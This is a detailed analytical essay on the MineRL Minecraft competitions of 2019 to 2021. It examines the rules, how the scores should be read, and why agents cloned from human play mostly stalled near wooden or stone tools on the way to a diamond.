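# Why agents cloned from human play stalled on the way to a diamond in the MineRL competitions

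## The diamond task and the rules of the three competitions

Minecraft is a video game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks, which players dig up, carry off and turn into tools and buildings. Every new game generates a new world. From 2019 to 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several partner institutions ran a yearly Minecraft competition called MineRL as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The task each year was to build an agent, a program that plays the game, that could start with nothing and obtain a diamond. The organisers supplied a large collection of recorded human play for the agents to learn from. Several teams took the most direct approach and trained a neural network to copy the recordings. Such agents usually got no further than wooden or stone tools.

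### From log to diamond

*NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first competition, set the rules for an episode, or single game, that all three years kept. The agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory, and the episode ends when the agent dies, obtains a diamond or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. An experienced human needs 5 to 15 minutes to obtain a diamond, according to *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020), which describes the agent that came fifth in 2019.

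Between the first log and the diamond lie ten other items. Each is there because something later in the chain depends on it.

| Item | How the agent gets it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Chops a tree | Nothing |
| Planks | Crafts them | Logs |
| Stick | Crafts it | Planks |
| Crafting table | Crafts it | Planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Crafts it beside the table | Planks, sticks |
| Cobblestone | Mines stone | Wooden pickaxe |
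| Furnace | Crafts it beside the table | Cobblestone |
| Stone pickaxe | Crafts it beside the table | Cobblestone, sticks |
| Iron ore | Mines it underground | Stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | Smelts it beside the furnace | Iron ore, fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | Crafts it beside the table | Iron ingots, sticks |
| Diamond | Mines it underground | Iron pickaxe |

The agent gathers logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds from the world and makes the other eight items. It can't skip steps, because stone broken by hand yields nothing. Iron is about 20 times as common as diamond, and the organisers judged it practically impossible for an agent to reach a diamond by trying actions at random.

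The wooden pickaxe deserves a closer look, because it is the first item that takes several crafting steps in a row. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SEIHAI*, describe the sequence in their paper on the agent of that name, which won the 2020 competition. Starting from logs, the agent must:

1. craft the logs into planks;
2. craft some of the planks into sticks;
3. craft more of the planks into a crafting table;
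4. place the table on free ground;
5. stay close to the table and craft the pickaxe.

The agent can make the sticks before or after it makes and places the table. The quantities matter more than the order. Under the game's recipes, a log gives four planks. The table takes four planks, a batch of sticks two and the pickaxe itself three, for a total of nine. Two logs give only eight, so the agent needs at least three. The agent earns a reward only the first time it obtains each item on the list, so the second and third logs earn no reward even though the pickaxe depends on them.

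### What the agent receives and what it can do

Each action advances the game by a twentieth of a second. Before each action, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the view through its character's eyes and a count of the items it carries. MineRL's documentation, *General Information*, lists 18 countable items, along with the type and wear of the tool in the character's hand.

An action has many parts, and the agent sets all of them at once:

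- eight on-off controls: forward, back, left, right, jump, sneak, sprint and attack (holding down attack is also how a player chops and digs);
- two numbers that turn the camera, one up or down and one sideways, by as much as 180 degrees;
- five commands with a menu of options: craft by hand, craft near a table, smelt near a furnace, place a block, and equip a tool.

Leaving the camera aside, these controls allow about 1.7 million different combinations at every step, nearly all of them useless at any given moment.

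The crafting commands make the task easier than the ordinary game. A human player has to make an item through a crafting screen, whereas the agent issues a single command such as "craft planks", and the item appears if the ingredients are there. The agent still has to equip a finished pickaxe before using it, and MineRL's documentation page *Environment Handlers* warns that the equip command typically takes two further steps to show any effect. Anyone repeating the experiments should also check the software version, because a later release gives the agent only a larger image, 640 by 360 pixels, in most environments, according to its edition of MineRL's *General Information*.

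### Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In these competitions it was nearly always a neural network. Behavioural cloning trains that network by supervised learning, in the same way as one trains a network to label photographs. The examples are recorded moments of human play. Each pairs an observation $o_i$ (the image and the inventory) with the action $a_i$ that the human took. The network, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ to every action it might take, and training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss

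$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded moments. If the network gave the human's actual choice a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The loss is therefore small when the network finds the humans unsurprising.

Kanervisto and colleagues gave each part of an action its own probability distribution and treated the parts as independent, so the logarithm above becomes a sum with one term for each part. They describe their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When the recorded action is treated as certain, this equals the formula above. During play, their agent drew each part of its action at random according to these probabilities.

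Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and needs no recordings at all. The agent acts in the game, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of the return

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The two methods have opposite weaknesses here. A reinforcement learner has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on a reward, and in this task rewards are few and far apart. A cloned agent has an example to follow from the first frame, but no reward appears anywhere in its loss. The loss measures agreement with the human, moment by moment, and is blind to whether the agent ever obtains anything.

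### The human recordings

The organisers gathered their data by running a public Minecraft server. Players consented on a website and installed an add-on that recorded the traffic between their computer and the server. The organisers could use this traffic to replay each game and render it again as images and actions, with different textures or lighting. The dataset contained over 60 million pairs of observation and action, which at 20 a second is more than 800 hours of play. Most of it falls within the range of expert speed, which the organisers set by timing players with at least five years' experience.

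Those hours cover seven kinds of task. In one, the player starts in a forest with an iron axe and collects 64 logs. In others, the player travels to a marked spot, cooks meat, makes a bed or plays freely. Mao and colleagues point out that only 211 recordings show the diamond task. If each had lasted the full 15 minutes that an agent gets, they would amount to 3.8 million frames, about 6 per cent of the total. Recordings of a related task, in which players start with nothing and stop at the iron pickaxe, add examples of everything except the diamond. The total of 60 million frames therefore greatly overstates the data relevant to cloning human play on the diamond task.

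The humans also had information and abilities that the agents lacked. In *Wall torches*, a post on the competition's forum, a participant noted that the people in the recordings had sound and a sharper picture, could see and restore their health, and could make ladders and swords.

### The rules, year by year

The organisers wanted general learning methods that work with little practice in the game, and they wrote the rules to block other ways of winning. The 2021 competition had a research track that kept the strict rules and an intro track that dropped most of them.

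| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 research track | 2021 intro track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game steps allowed in training | 8 million | 8 million, or none in the imitation-only track | 8 million | No limit |
| Who ran the final training | Organisers, up to 6 days | Organisers, up to 4 days | Organisers, up to 4 days | The team, on any hardware |
| Inventory and actions | Readable | Obfuscated | Obfuscated | Readable |
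| Hand-written switching between policies | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Hand-written choice of actions | Allowed if it ignored the state of the game | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Eight million steps are about 110 hours of play, or some 440 full-length episodes. Skipped frames counted towards the total. Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021) report in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* that well-known reinforcement learning systems needed 44 million to over 200 million frames to match humans at Atari games, which are far simpler. The budget thus ruled out learning by sheer volume of trial and error, but it did not limit copying the recordings, which uses no game steps.

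The organisers also retrained the teams' agents. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked in the first year. In the opening round, teams submitted trained agents along with their code. In the final round, they submitted only the training program, and the organisers ran it from random weights in a version of the game with unfamiliar textures and altered actions. The organisers also deleted any file above 4 megabytes. Teams therefore could not bring in a network trained for months elsewhere, or enter the luckiest of many training runs done at home. The new textures penalised anything that relied on the exact look of the original game.

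The hardest rule to enforce concerned human knowledge of Minecraft. Many teams divided the task among several sub-policies, each handling one stage, with a scheduler to choose between them. In 2019 teams could train a scheduler but not write one by hand, so they could not, for example, tell the agent to switch sub-policies once it held a certain number of logs. They could still fix some choices of action in advance, as long as these did not depend on the state of the game, and all of the top nine teams did so to shorten the list of actions. The organisers spent more hours than they had expected reading code to find forbidden hand-written rules.

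In 2020 the organisers made such rules nearly impossible to write by obfuscating the actions and the inventory. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organisers trained two neural networks, an encoder that turns any action into a list of 64 numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into the action. They treated the inventory and the recordings in the same way. An agent now received the unchanged image plus 64 numbers of unknown meaning, and had to respond with 64 numbers. Nobody could write "if the agent has three logs, craft planks" without knowing which numbers stood for logs or for crafting. The organisers changed the encoding for the final round, so a team that had worked it out in the first round would have gained nothing.

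The written rules became stricter as well. They now banned combined actions such as "walk forward for 2 seconds", extra rewards for approaching tree-like objects, and hand-made image filters. Learned schedulers remained legal, as did publicly available networks that had not been trained on Minecraft. The organisers enforced the rules even after the 2020 competition had ended, disqualifying the team that had finished first and leaving SEIHAI as the winner.

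The same year, the organisers added a second track for agents that learned only from the recordings and did not play the game until the organisers tested them. This excluded reinforcement learning through play, and the organisers hoped it would show how far demonstrations alone could take an agent. They dropped the track a year later because, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), participants tended to combine imitation with reinforcement learning anyway. Agents trained purely by imitation could still enter the research track, where they competed against agents that used both methods.

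The organisers added an intro track in 2021 because the rest of the competition was so difficult. Teams could write any behaviour by hand, train for as long as they liked and submit only the finished agent. The inventory and the actions were in plain form. The only rule was that teams could not modify the game, and the organisers still tested every agent in worlds that were new to it. One of the organisers' starter programs was just a fixed sequence of actions, and another combined hand-written behaviour with behavioural cloning. The organisers closed the track a few weeks before the research track's first round ended, to encourage teams to move on to the harder version.

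## How to read the scores, and how far cloned agents got

An agent earns a reward for each of the twelve items in the chain, and the rewards roughly double from one item to the next. Kanervisto and colleagues explain in the organisers' report on the 2021 competition that they wanted an agent that gets close to a diamond to rank above one that reliably collects the early items. A team's score is the average total reward per episode over 100 or 200 episodes.

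| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The total usually shows where an episode ended. For example, an agent that scored 19 made a wooden pickaxe but never picked up any cobblestone. Totals of 7 and 67 are ambiguous because neighbouring items carry the same reward. An agent with 7 has either sticks or a crafting table, and one with 67 has either a furnace or a stone pickaxe. An agent can also put off making a furnace, which it needs to smelt ore but not to mine it. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020)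 reports a best episode of 131 for one of its cloned agents. That total isn't in the table, but it equals 163 minus the 32 points for a furnace.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose two agents play 100 episodes each. The first stops at the crafting table in 88 of them and gets as far as the stone pickaxe and furnace in the other 12. Its score is (88 × 11 + 12 × 99) / 100, or about 21.6. The second makes a wooden pickaxe every time but gets no further, so its score is 19. The first agent ranks higher even though it makes a wooden pickaxe in only 12 episodes. It needs to improve at crafting the wooden pickaxe, while the second needs to improve at mining stone.

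The score can be written as

$$S = \sum_{k} r_k\, p_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for item $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of episodes in which the agent obtains it. Because the rewards grow so quickly, a small share late in the chain outweighs a large share at the start. An agent that finds a log in every episode gains 1 point for it. A single diamond in 100 episodes would add 15.7 points to the average, counting the items on the way to it, which is more than the whole final score of most teams.

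The best published example comes from the team HelloWorld, whose SEIHAI agent scored 39.55 in 2020. Mao and colleagues list how many of the agent's 200 final episodes ended at each total.

| Total | Last item | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 72 |
| 1 | Log | 11 |
| 3 | Planks | 15 |
| 7 | Stick | 3 |
| 11 | Crafting table | 6 |
| 19 | Wooden pickaxe | 20 |
| 35 | Cobblestone | 9 |
| 67 | Stone pickaxe | 2 |
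| 99 | Furnace | 47 |
| 163 | Iron ore | 14 |

These counts add up to 199. The missing episode probably scored 3, since that would make the average 39.55. The median episode scored 7, and more than half of the episodes ended without a wooden pickaxe. The 61 episodes that reached 99 or 163 earned 88 per cent of all points. The agent stopped just past cobblestone in 9 episodes, although a reader who saw only the average might place it there.

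Most teams published a score but no such list. The score still limits how often an agent can have made a given item. An episode with a stone pickaxe is worth at least 67 points, so an agent with an average score of $S$ can have made one in at most $S/67$ of its episodes. This limit is loose. For HelloWorld it is 59 per cent, but the agent made a stone pickaxe in only 31.5 per cent of its episodes.

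### The final results

The table below gives the final-round scores of the leading entries and the best-documented cloned agents. "Imitation alone" means the agent learned only from the human recordings, without practice in the game.

| Year | Place | Entry | Score | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | CDS | 61.61 | No |
| 2019 | 2 | mc_rl | 42.41 | Yes |
| 2019 | 5 | UEFDRL | 17.90 | Yes |
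| 2020 | 1 | HelloWorld | 39.55 | No |
| 2020 | 2 | michal_opanowicz | 13.29 | Yes |
| 2020 | 3 | NoActionWasted | 12.79 | Unclear |
| 2021, research track | 1 | X3 | 76.97 | No |
| 2021, research track | 2 | WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | Yes |
| 2021, research track | 3 | SneakySquids | 14.35 | Yes |
| For reference | | Cloning baseline | 2.40 | Yes |
| For reference | | Human recordings | about 1,004 | |

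No entry in the table obtained a diamond. The only agents to do so played in the 2021 intro track, where the top score was 645.55.

The best entry trained by imitation alone came second every year. Its score was 69 per cent of the winner's in 2019, 34 per cent in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2021. An episode in which the agent makes a stone pickaxe scores at least 67, so dividing an agent's average score by 67 gives the largest share of episodes in which it could have made one. That share is 34 per cent for WinOrGoHome and at most 27 per cent for UEFDRL, michal_opanowicz and SneakySquids. Only mc_rl scored high enough that it could have made a stone pickaxe in most episodes.

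*JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021), which describes X3's winning agent, reports the baseline's score of 2.40 points. With that score, the baseline could have made a wooden pickaxe in at most 13 per cent of its episodes. The agents that scored 2.40 and 22.97 both faced the obfuscated version of the task, so the gap between their scores measures how much careful engineering can add to plain cloning.

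Scheller and colleagues report a human average of 1,004. An episode without a diamond scores at most 547, so this average implies that between 45 and 64 per cent of the recordings ended with a diamond. The players also had more time, with recordings of up to 60,000 frames, or 50 minutes, whereas an agent has 15 minutes. The human average is therefore a rough indication of what the demonstrations contain, and an agent that copied them perfectly might well score less under the competition's time limit.

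Three entries in the record need explanation. The first is NoActionWasted. Guss and colleagues place the team in the imitation-only track of 2020, but also describe how it refined its network by reinforcement learning. They don't say whether the score of 12.79 came from the refined version. In 2021 WinOrGoHome built on NoActionWasted's method, and the organisers' account of that method mentions only behavioural cloning. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the score came from a purely cloned agent.

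The organisers and the team disagree about whether mc_rl's agent was hierarchical. Milani and colleagues write that the team trained "hierarchical policies", which would mean several sub-policies under a scheduler. The team's own report, *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020), describes a single network that receives the image and the inventory and picks one of 130 actions. The team's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand and because Lin and colleagues also class the method as end-to-end learning, in contrast to the hierarchical agents. The organisers seem to have used "hierarchical" loosely, since they also apply it to the third-placed team, i4DS, whose agent was a single policy network according to Scheller and colleagues, who built it. A little doubt remains because Amiranashvili and colleagues call the competition entry an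 early form of their approach and do not list what they changed afterwards. On balance, mc_rl counts as a single policy, and its 42.41 is the highest final score that imitation alone achieved in the three years.

UEFDRL's agent may not have been the only cloned agent near the top in 2019. Kanervisto and colleagues, who built it, learned from other participants that at least two teams with equal or higher scores had also used cloning without reinforcement learning. They do not name the teams.

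The organisers disqualified the team cit-ec.de after the 2020 competition, but Guss and colleagues still list it in first place with 72.51, well ahead of HelloWorld. Kanervisto and colleagues mention the disqualification in a footnote to the 2021 report but do not name the rule broken. Mao and colleagues had already left the team out of their table. Any average that includes the disqualified score is misleading. For example, Guss and colleagues compare the mean of the top nine teams in 2019, 25.84, with that of 2020, 16.42. Only seven teams scored above zero in the 2020 final, so the second mean includes two zeros, and cit-ec.de supplied almost half the points. Without that team, the mean for 2020 is 8.4.

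The 2021 ranking has a smaller discrepancy. Lin and colleagues list a team called MCAgent in third place with a score of 18.98, but the organisers' final table omits that team and puts SneakySquids third.

### Where the cloned agents stopped

UEFDRL's results show that a slight drop in score can combine a large decline at one step with improvement at later ones. Its score fell from 21.7 in the first round to 17.9 in the final round, after the organisers had retrained the agent. In the first round, the agent made a wooden pickaxe in half of the games in which it made a crafting table. In the final round, it did so in only a fifth. But once it had a wooden pickaxe, the final agent obtained cobblestone and a stone pickaxe more reliably than the earlier one. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that the final agent could have beaten the first-round score if it had learned to craft the wooden pickaxe.

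The agent by michal_opanowicz stopped in the same part of the chain. In most episodes the last item it obtained was a stick or a crafting table, for a total score of 7 or 11. Its average of 13.29 is higher than either, so a minority of episodes must have gone well beyond the table.

For 2021, the organisers measured how often the top research-track agents obtained each item over 100 episodes. The rate dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe. The intro-track winner, whose team had designed the agent's actions by hand, showed no such drop.

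Amiranashvili and colleagues kept working on mc_rl's agent after the competition, and a later version got further, with an average score of 74.5, still without any practice in the game. It made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of its episodes. It sometimes obtained an iron ingot, but it made an iron pickaxe in only about 1 per cent of episodes. Cloned agents can therefore get past the wooden pickaxe, at least when the inventory and actions are readable, though this one usually stalled at the iron stage.

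### Comparing scores from different years

The 2019 scores are not directly comparable with later ones because obfuscation began only in 2020. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to this change, so the drop from UEFDRL's 17.90 to michal_opanowicz's 13.29 is not evidence that cloning methods got worse.

The rules for 2020 and for the 2021 research track were almost the same, and Lin and colleagues call the results directly comparable. However, the competition server moved from MineRL 0.3.7 to 0.4.2 in 2021, and according to their paper many teams lost points as a result. X3's agent had scored over 100 in the team's own tests on the older version. The paper also gives the agent's conditional success rates, meaning the share of episodes that completed each stage among those that completed the stage before. They are 92 per cent for the first log, 96 for the wooden pickaxe, 96 for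 cobblestone, 87 for the furnace stage, 46 for iron ore and 11 for the iron pickaxe. An agent with these rates would average about 114 points, so they can't describe the agent that scored 76.97 on the server. If the new version did lower scores, X3 led HelloWorld, and WinOrGoHome led NoActionWasted, by more than the table suggests.

Every final score is also the best of several attempts. In 2019 each team could submit up to five training programs for the final round. Amiranashvili and colleagues report that their 42.41 was the best of four training runs. AIcrowd, which hosted the competitions, lists some of the lower results in its submission logs. Its *NeurIPS 2019* page lists a second UEFDRL run at 11.73, against a best of 17.90. The 2020 log lists another HelloWorld submission at 18.22, less than half of the winning score, and two by michal_opanowicz at 10.08 and 3.90. Teams could change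 their code between submissions, so these gaps reflect both luck and real improvement.

Chance also affects the result of a single evaluation. In HelloWorld's list of episodes, the totals have a standard deviation of about 52 points, so the average over 200 episodes has a standard error of 3.7. A repeat with the same agent could easily have produced an average anywhere from 32 to 47. The organisers used only 100 episodes in 2019 and 2021, which would raise the standard error for the same agent to 5.2. Agents that seldom reach the large rewards vary less, but a difference as small as that between 13.29 and 12.79 still does not show which agent was better.

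Scores from different rounds or computers are not safe to compare either. SneakySquids' score fell from 22.54 in the first round of 2021 to 14.35 in the final, while WinOrGoHome's rose from 10.55 to 22.97. UEFDRL's agents scored much lower on the team's own machines than on the competition server. The team could not identify why, and other participants told it they had seen the same. mc_rl's later agent scored 74.5, but this was also in the team's own tests, with different textures from those in the final, so it does not show that the agent would have beaten CDS's 61.61.

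## Training one network to copy human players

In the 2019 final, mc_rl scored more than twice as much as UEFDRL, although each team trained a single policy by cloning the same collection of recordings. Luck explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from decisions that the loss formula doesn't determine, such as which recordings to use, how to represent an action and when to stop training.

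### Selecting the recordings

Cloning gives a frame from a failed game as much weight as one from a successful game, so several teams removed the failures before training. Amiranashvili and colleagues, who built mc_rl's agent, kept only games in which the player reached the target item within the agent's time limit. NoActionWasted also used only successful games in 2020, and Guss and colleagues report that this consistently improved the team's results. SneakySquids dropped below-average demonstrations in 2021. Filtering left less training data, and recordings of the diamond task were already scarce.

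UEFDRL and mc_rl also deleted every frame in which the player did nothing. People pause to think or look around. An agent that copies a pause receives almost the same image at the next step, so it is likely to pause again and waste more of its 15 minutes.

### Turning human input into a list of actions

UEFDRL removed five controls: left, right, back, sneak and sprint. It reduced the camera to three options on each axis: turn two degrees one way, turn two degrees the other way, or stay still. The team labelled a frame as a turn if the human had turned by more than one degree. This left ten separate decisions at each step, and the network output a separate set of probabilities for each.

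A network that chooses each control independently can produce combinations that no human used. Suppose that in some situation half the players walk forward while jumping and the other half stand still and attack. The network gives walking, jumping and attacking a probability of 0.5 each, so only a quarter of its draws match what either group did. The rest are other combinations, such as jumping on the spot or attacking while walking.

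mc_rl avoided this by making one list of whole actions. The team allowed at most three movement controls at a time and removed contradictory pairs such as forward and back, which left 112 combinations. With 18 commands for crafting, equipping and placing, the list came to 130 actions, and the network chose one of them at each step. A turn was always about 22.5 degrees. Since humans turn the camera slowly, the team labelled a frame as a turn if the camera moved more than 11.25 degrees over the next three frames. The agent also jumped at every step unless it was attacking, which presumably helped it over uneven ground.

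From 2020 obfuscation prevented the teams from editing the actions in this way. NoActionWasted tried training a network on the encoded actions directly, without success. It then used k-means clustering, as did at least three other teams among the top nine. This method replaces the recorded actions $a_i$ with a short list of $K$ typical ones, the cluster centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$, chosen to minimise

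$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert a_i - c_k \rVert^2.$$

AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Research track*, a starter program for the 2021 competition, shows the whole procedure:

1. load up to 400,000 recorded frames and their actions;
2. find 100 cluster centres among the actions;
3. label each recorded action with the number of its nearest centre;
4. train a small network to predict that number from the image;
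5. during play, draw a cluster at random according to the predicted probabilities and send its centre to the game.

Training takes 10 to 15 minutes. The network receives no inventory data, so its actions cannot depend on whether the agent has the ingredients for a pickaxe. This may be one reason the organisers' cloning baseline scored only 2.40.

The number of clusters matters because the formula sums the error over all frames. Placing a centre on an action that occurs once in 10,000 frames reduces the error in very few of them, whereas splitting a common camera movement in two reduces it in thousands. With too few clusters, the method therefore places every centre on walking, looking or chopping. A crafting command then gets the label of the nearest common action, and the agent cannot craft that item, however well it learns. MineRL's tutorial *K-means exploration* uses 32 clusters on the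 tree-chopping recordings, which require no crafting. For the diamond task, michal_opanowicz used 120 and NoActionWasted 150. NoActionWasted found that with fewer clusters some rare but important actions disappeared. In the forum post *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, karolisram (2021), a 2020 competitor, reports that some agents also had no action for looking up.

### Repeated actions and memory

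Many Minecraft tasks consist of doing the same thing for several seconds. UEFDRL's agent held each action for four steps, or a fifth of a second, which cut the decisions in a full episode from 18,000 to 4,500. NoActionWasted let the network choose how long to repeat each action and found that this helped considerably. A fixed repeat is simpler, but it gives the agent the same coarse control whether it is chopping a tree or lining up its view with a crafting table.

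The teams disagreed about memory. UEFDRL's network received only the current image and inventory. Kanervisto and colleagues had found in internal experiments that past frames made their agent worse, and they argued that no stage of the task strictly requires memory. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) explains how extra information can do harm. In the shooting game Doom, firing a plasma weapon produces a blue flash that lasts for many frames. Most recorded frames of a player firing therefore show the flash, and a cloned network learns to fire when the flash is present, even though the flash is an effect of firing, not a reason to fire. Past frames and actions add more misleading clues. In the diamond task, the best predictor of whether a player is attacking now is whether the player was attacking a twentieth of a second ago.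 A network can therefore achieve a low loss by repeating its previous action, without learning when to start or stop.

Still, michal_opanowicz and NoActionWasted both used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next, and SneakySquids' network took the last ten seconds of play as input. The competition scores don't show whether memory helped, because these teams had to work with encoded actions and inventories, while UEFDRL and mc_rl did not. Memory is evidently not needed to reach stone tools, though, since the network that Amiranashvili and colleagues describe has none.

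### Altering the images

Image augmentation makes small random changes to the training images so that the network does not depend on irrelevant details. It looked especially promising in a competition whose final round used unfamiliar textures.

Mirroring the image was the most useful change. Flipping a recording from left to right, and swapping the left and right actions to match, produces a second valid recording. In tests by Amiranashvili and colleagues, flipping raised the average score from 28.8 to 49.7. None of the other changes clearly improved on flipping alone. Adding random sharpness gave 50.8, contrast 47.8, posterisation (which reduces the number of colours) 42.0, and brightness combined with blanked-out rectangles 39.9. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

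UEFDRL found that strong augmentation could lower an agent's score. The team began by varying contrast and brightness by up to 10 per cent, adding visible noise and flipping images. It then reduced the colour changes to 2 per cent and the noise to a quarter, so that a person could notice the difference only by comparing images side by side. This weaker version consistently did better. When Kanervisto and colleagues later retrained their final agent with the original strengths, it scored 6.0, well below all their runs with the weaker ones. They also tried every combination of the changes, and only brightness by itself scored above 8, reaching 11.5. One possible explanation is that in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, stone is distinguished from ore or dirt largely by slight differences in colour, but neither team tested this.

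### Choosing an action during play

During play, the agent can either take the most probable action or sample one according to the network's probabilities. Sampling worked much better for mc_rl, and it also did better in Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments on twelve other video games.

Drawing actions at random from the network's probabilities lets the agent take rare actions. Suppose it holds enough planks for a crafting table, and at each step the network gives "craft table" a probability of 10 per cent and "attack" 60 per cent. An agent that always takes the most probable action will never make the table, while one that draws at random has a 90 per cent chance of making it within 22 steps, or just over a second. Random draws can also free a stuck agent, because an agent without memory that always takes the most probable action will repeat it for as long as the image stays the same.

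Random draws also produce occasional bad actions, some of which set the agent back. UEFDRL's agent, for example, sometimes put away its pickaxe. During play, the team blocked the command that empties the agent's hand, and the agent's results improved.

Amiranashvili and colleagues compared the usual cloning loss with a margin loss, which is designed for agents that always take the top-scoring action. If the network gives action $a$ the score $f(o,a)$ and the human chose $a_h$, the margin loss is

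$$\max_a \left[ f(o,a) + m(a_h,a) \right] - f(o,a_h),$$

where $m$ is zero for the human's action and a fixed positive number for every other. The loss disappears once the human's action leads all others by that margin. The usual loss with random draws gave the best results. When the agent took the most probable action instead, it fell behind the agent trained with the margin loss. Adding a term to the margin loss that predicted future rewards made the agent worse.

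### UEFDRL's six training runs

UEFDRL chose cloning because the organisers would retrain its agent, and reinforcement learning is notorious for giving different results from one run to the next. The team expected supervised learning to give more consistent results.

Its network processed the image with residual blocks, groups of layers that add their output to their input. The network received the inventory twice, once alongside the processed image and again just before the output, so that holding logs could directly raise the probability of crafting planks. Training made 25 passes over the data and used 2.3 million batches of 32 recorded moments in total, which implies about 2.9 million moments per pass.

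The first source of instability was the order of the data. The supplied loading program read each recording from start to finish, so one batch might contain mostly tree chopping and a later one mostly mining. For the final round, the team put 500,000 moments into a buffer and drew batches from it at random. The standard deviation of the training loss was 0.028 with this buffer, down from 0.114 with a buffer of 10,000.

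The agents' play remained erratic even though the loss was steadier. After the competition, Kanervisto and colleagues ran the same program six times, three times at the original length and three times for longer, and tested the agents at intervals over 200 games. Play stopped improving consistently after two million updates, but the scores kept fluctuating. Stopping at a different moment could raise the score by 38 per cent, from 9.5 to 13.1. Gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero did not solve the problem.

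The team reports that the difference between 9.5 and 13.1 is statistically significant, but most differences between neighbouring test points are not. Single-game scores had a standard deviation of 10 to 16, so an average over 200 games has a standard error of about 1. Some of the 3.6-point gap is probably noise, because a high and a low score picked from many test points will differ partly by chance. But the same program did produce agents that needed very different amounts of help, since adding hand-written crafting raised the scores of the three shorter runs by 30, 37 and 92 per cent.

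### A single policy that made stone tools

After the 2019 competition, Amiranashvili and colleagues studied which choices had mattered. They used a version of the task that ended at the iron pickaxe, with the same time limit. They saved eight snapshots of the network during each training run, tested each over 100 episodes and took the best as the score of the run. The size of the part of the network that processes images made a large difference:

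| Image network | Average score over three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 residual blocks | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| 8 residual blocks | 49.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 residual blocks, twice as wide | 53.4 | 7.5 |

The last two networks performed too similarly to tell which is better from only three runs each. The smallest network has the same design as the one in AIcrowd's baseline, so a team that started from the baseline could have expected a large gain from replacing that network.

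The team then added the tree-chopping recordings, which contain images but no inventory. It paired each image with an inventory chosen at random from moments in the main recordings before the player had made planks. These pairs were artificial but plausible, since a player in a forest at the start of the game carries little. The extra data greatly improved the agent. The best agent trained this way scored 74.5, but comparing that with the 49.7 in the table overstates the gain, because 74.5 is the best of three runs and 49.7 is an average. The team concluded that even this large dataset might be too small for cloning.

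This agent made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of its episodes. Its single network had to complete the wooden-pickaxe sequence, then mine stone and craft again, without sub-policies or hand-written crafting rules. At least some of the cloned agents that stopped at wooden tools could therefore have gone further with a larger network, better-prepared data or a better list of actions. The experiments do not show which of these got the agent past the wooden pickaxe, because the team measured only their effect on the total score, not on individual items.

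The agent made an iron pickaxe in only about 1 per cent of episodes. It often got stuck in regions without trees, or buried underground without the materials to continue. It also had a readable inventory and a hand-edited list of actions, and the rules banned both from 2020.

### Cloning with encoded actions

The imitation-only entries of 2020 show how much harder the task became. The michal_opanowicz team took its agent's image network from mc_rl. The agent passed the encoded inventory through a separate layer, combined the result with the image features and fed both to an LSTM. The team trained the LSTM on sequences of 100 steps, and during play the agent sampled its actions from 120 clusters. It had many of the features that had worked for mc_rl, yet it usually did not get as far as the wooden pickaxe. NoActionWasted did slightly worse in the final, after scoring 16.48 in the first round.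 Guss and colleagues do not report tests that separate the effect of the encoding from that of the clusters or the LSTM.

In 2021 WinOrGoHome raised the score of NoActionWasted's method to 22.97 with four changes, which Kanervisto and colleagues list in the organisers' report. The network received the current reward as an input, which indicated how far along the item chain the agent was. Training gave more weight to frames in which the encoded inventory changed sharply, such as when the player crafted something. The network also learned to predict future rewards, and the learning rate fell steadily during training. The first two changes seem to recover information that a readable inventory would have provided. The report gives only the combined effect of all four changes.

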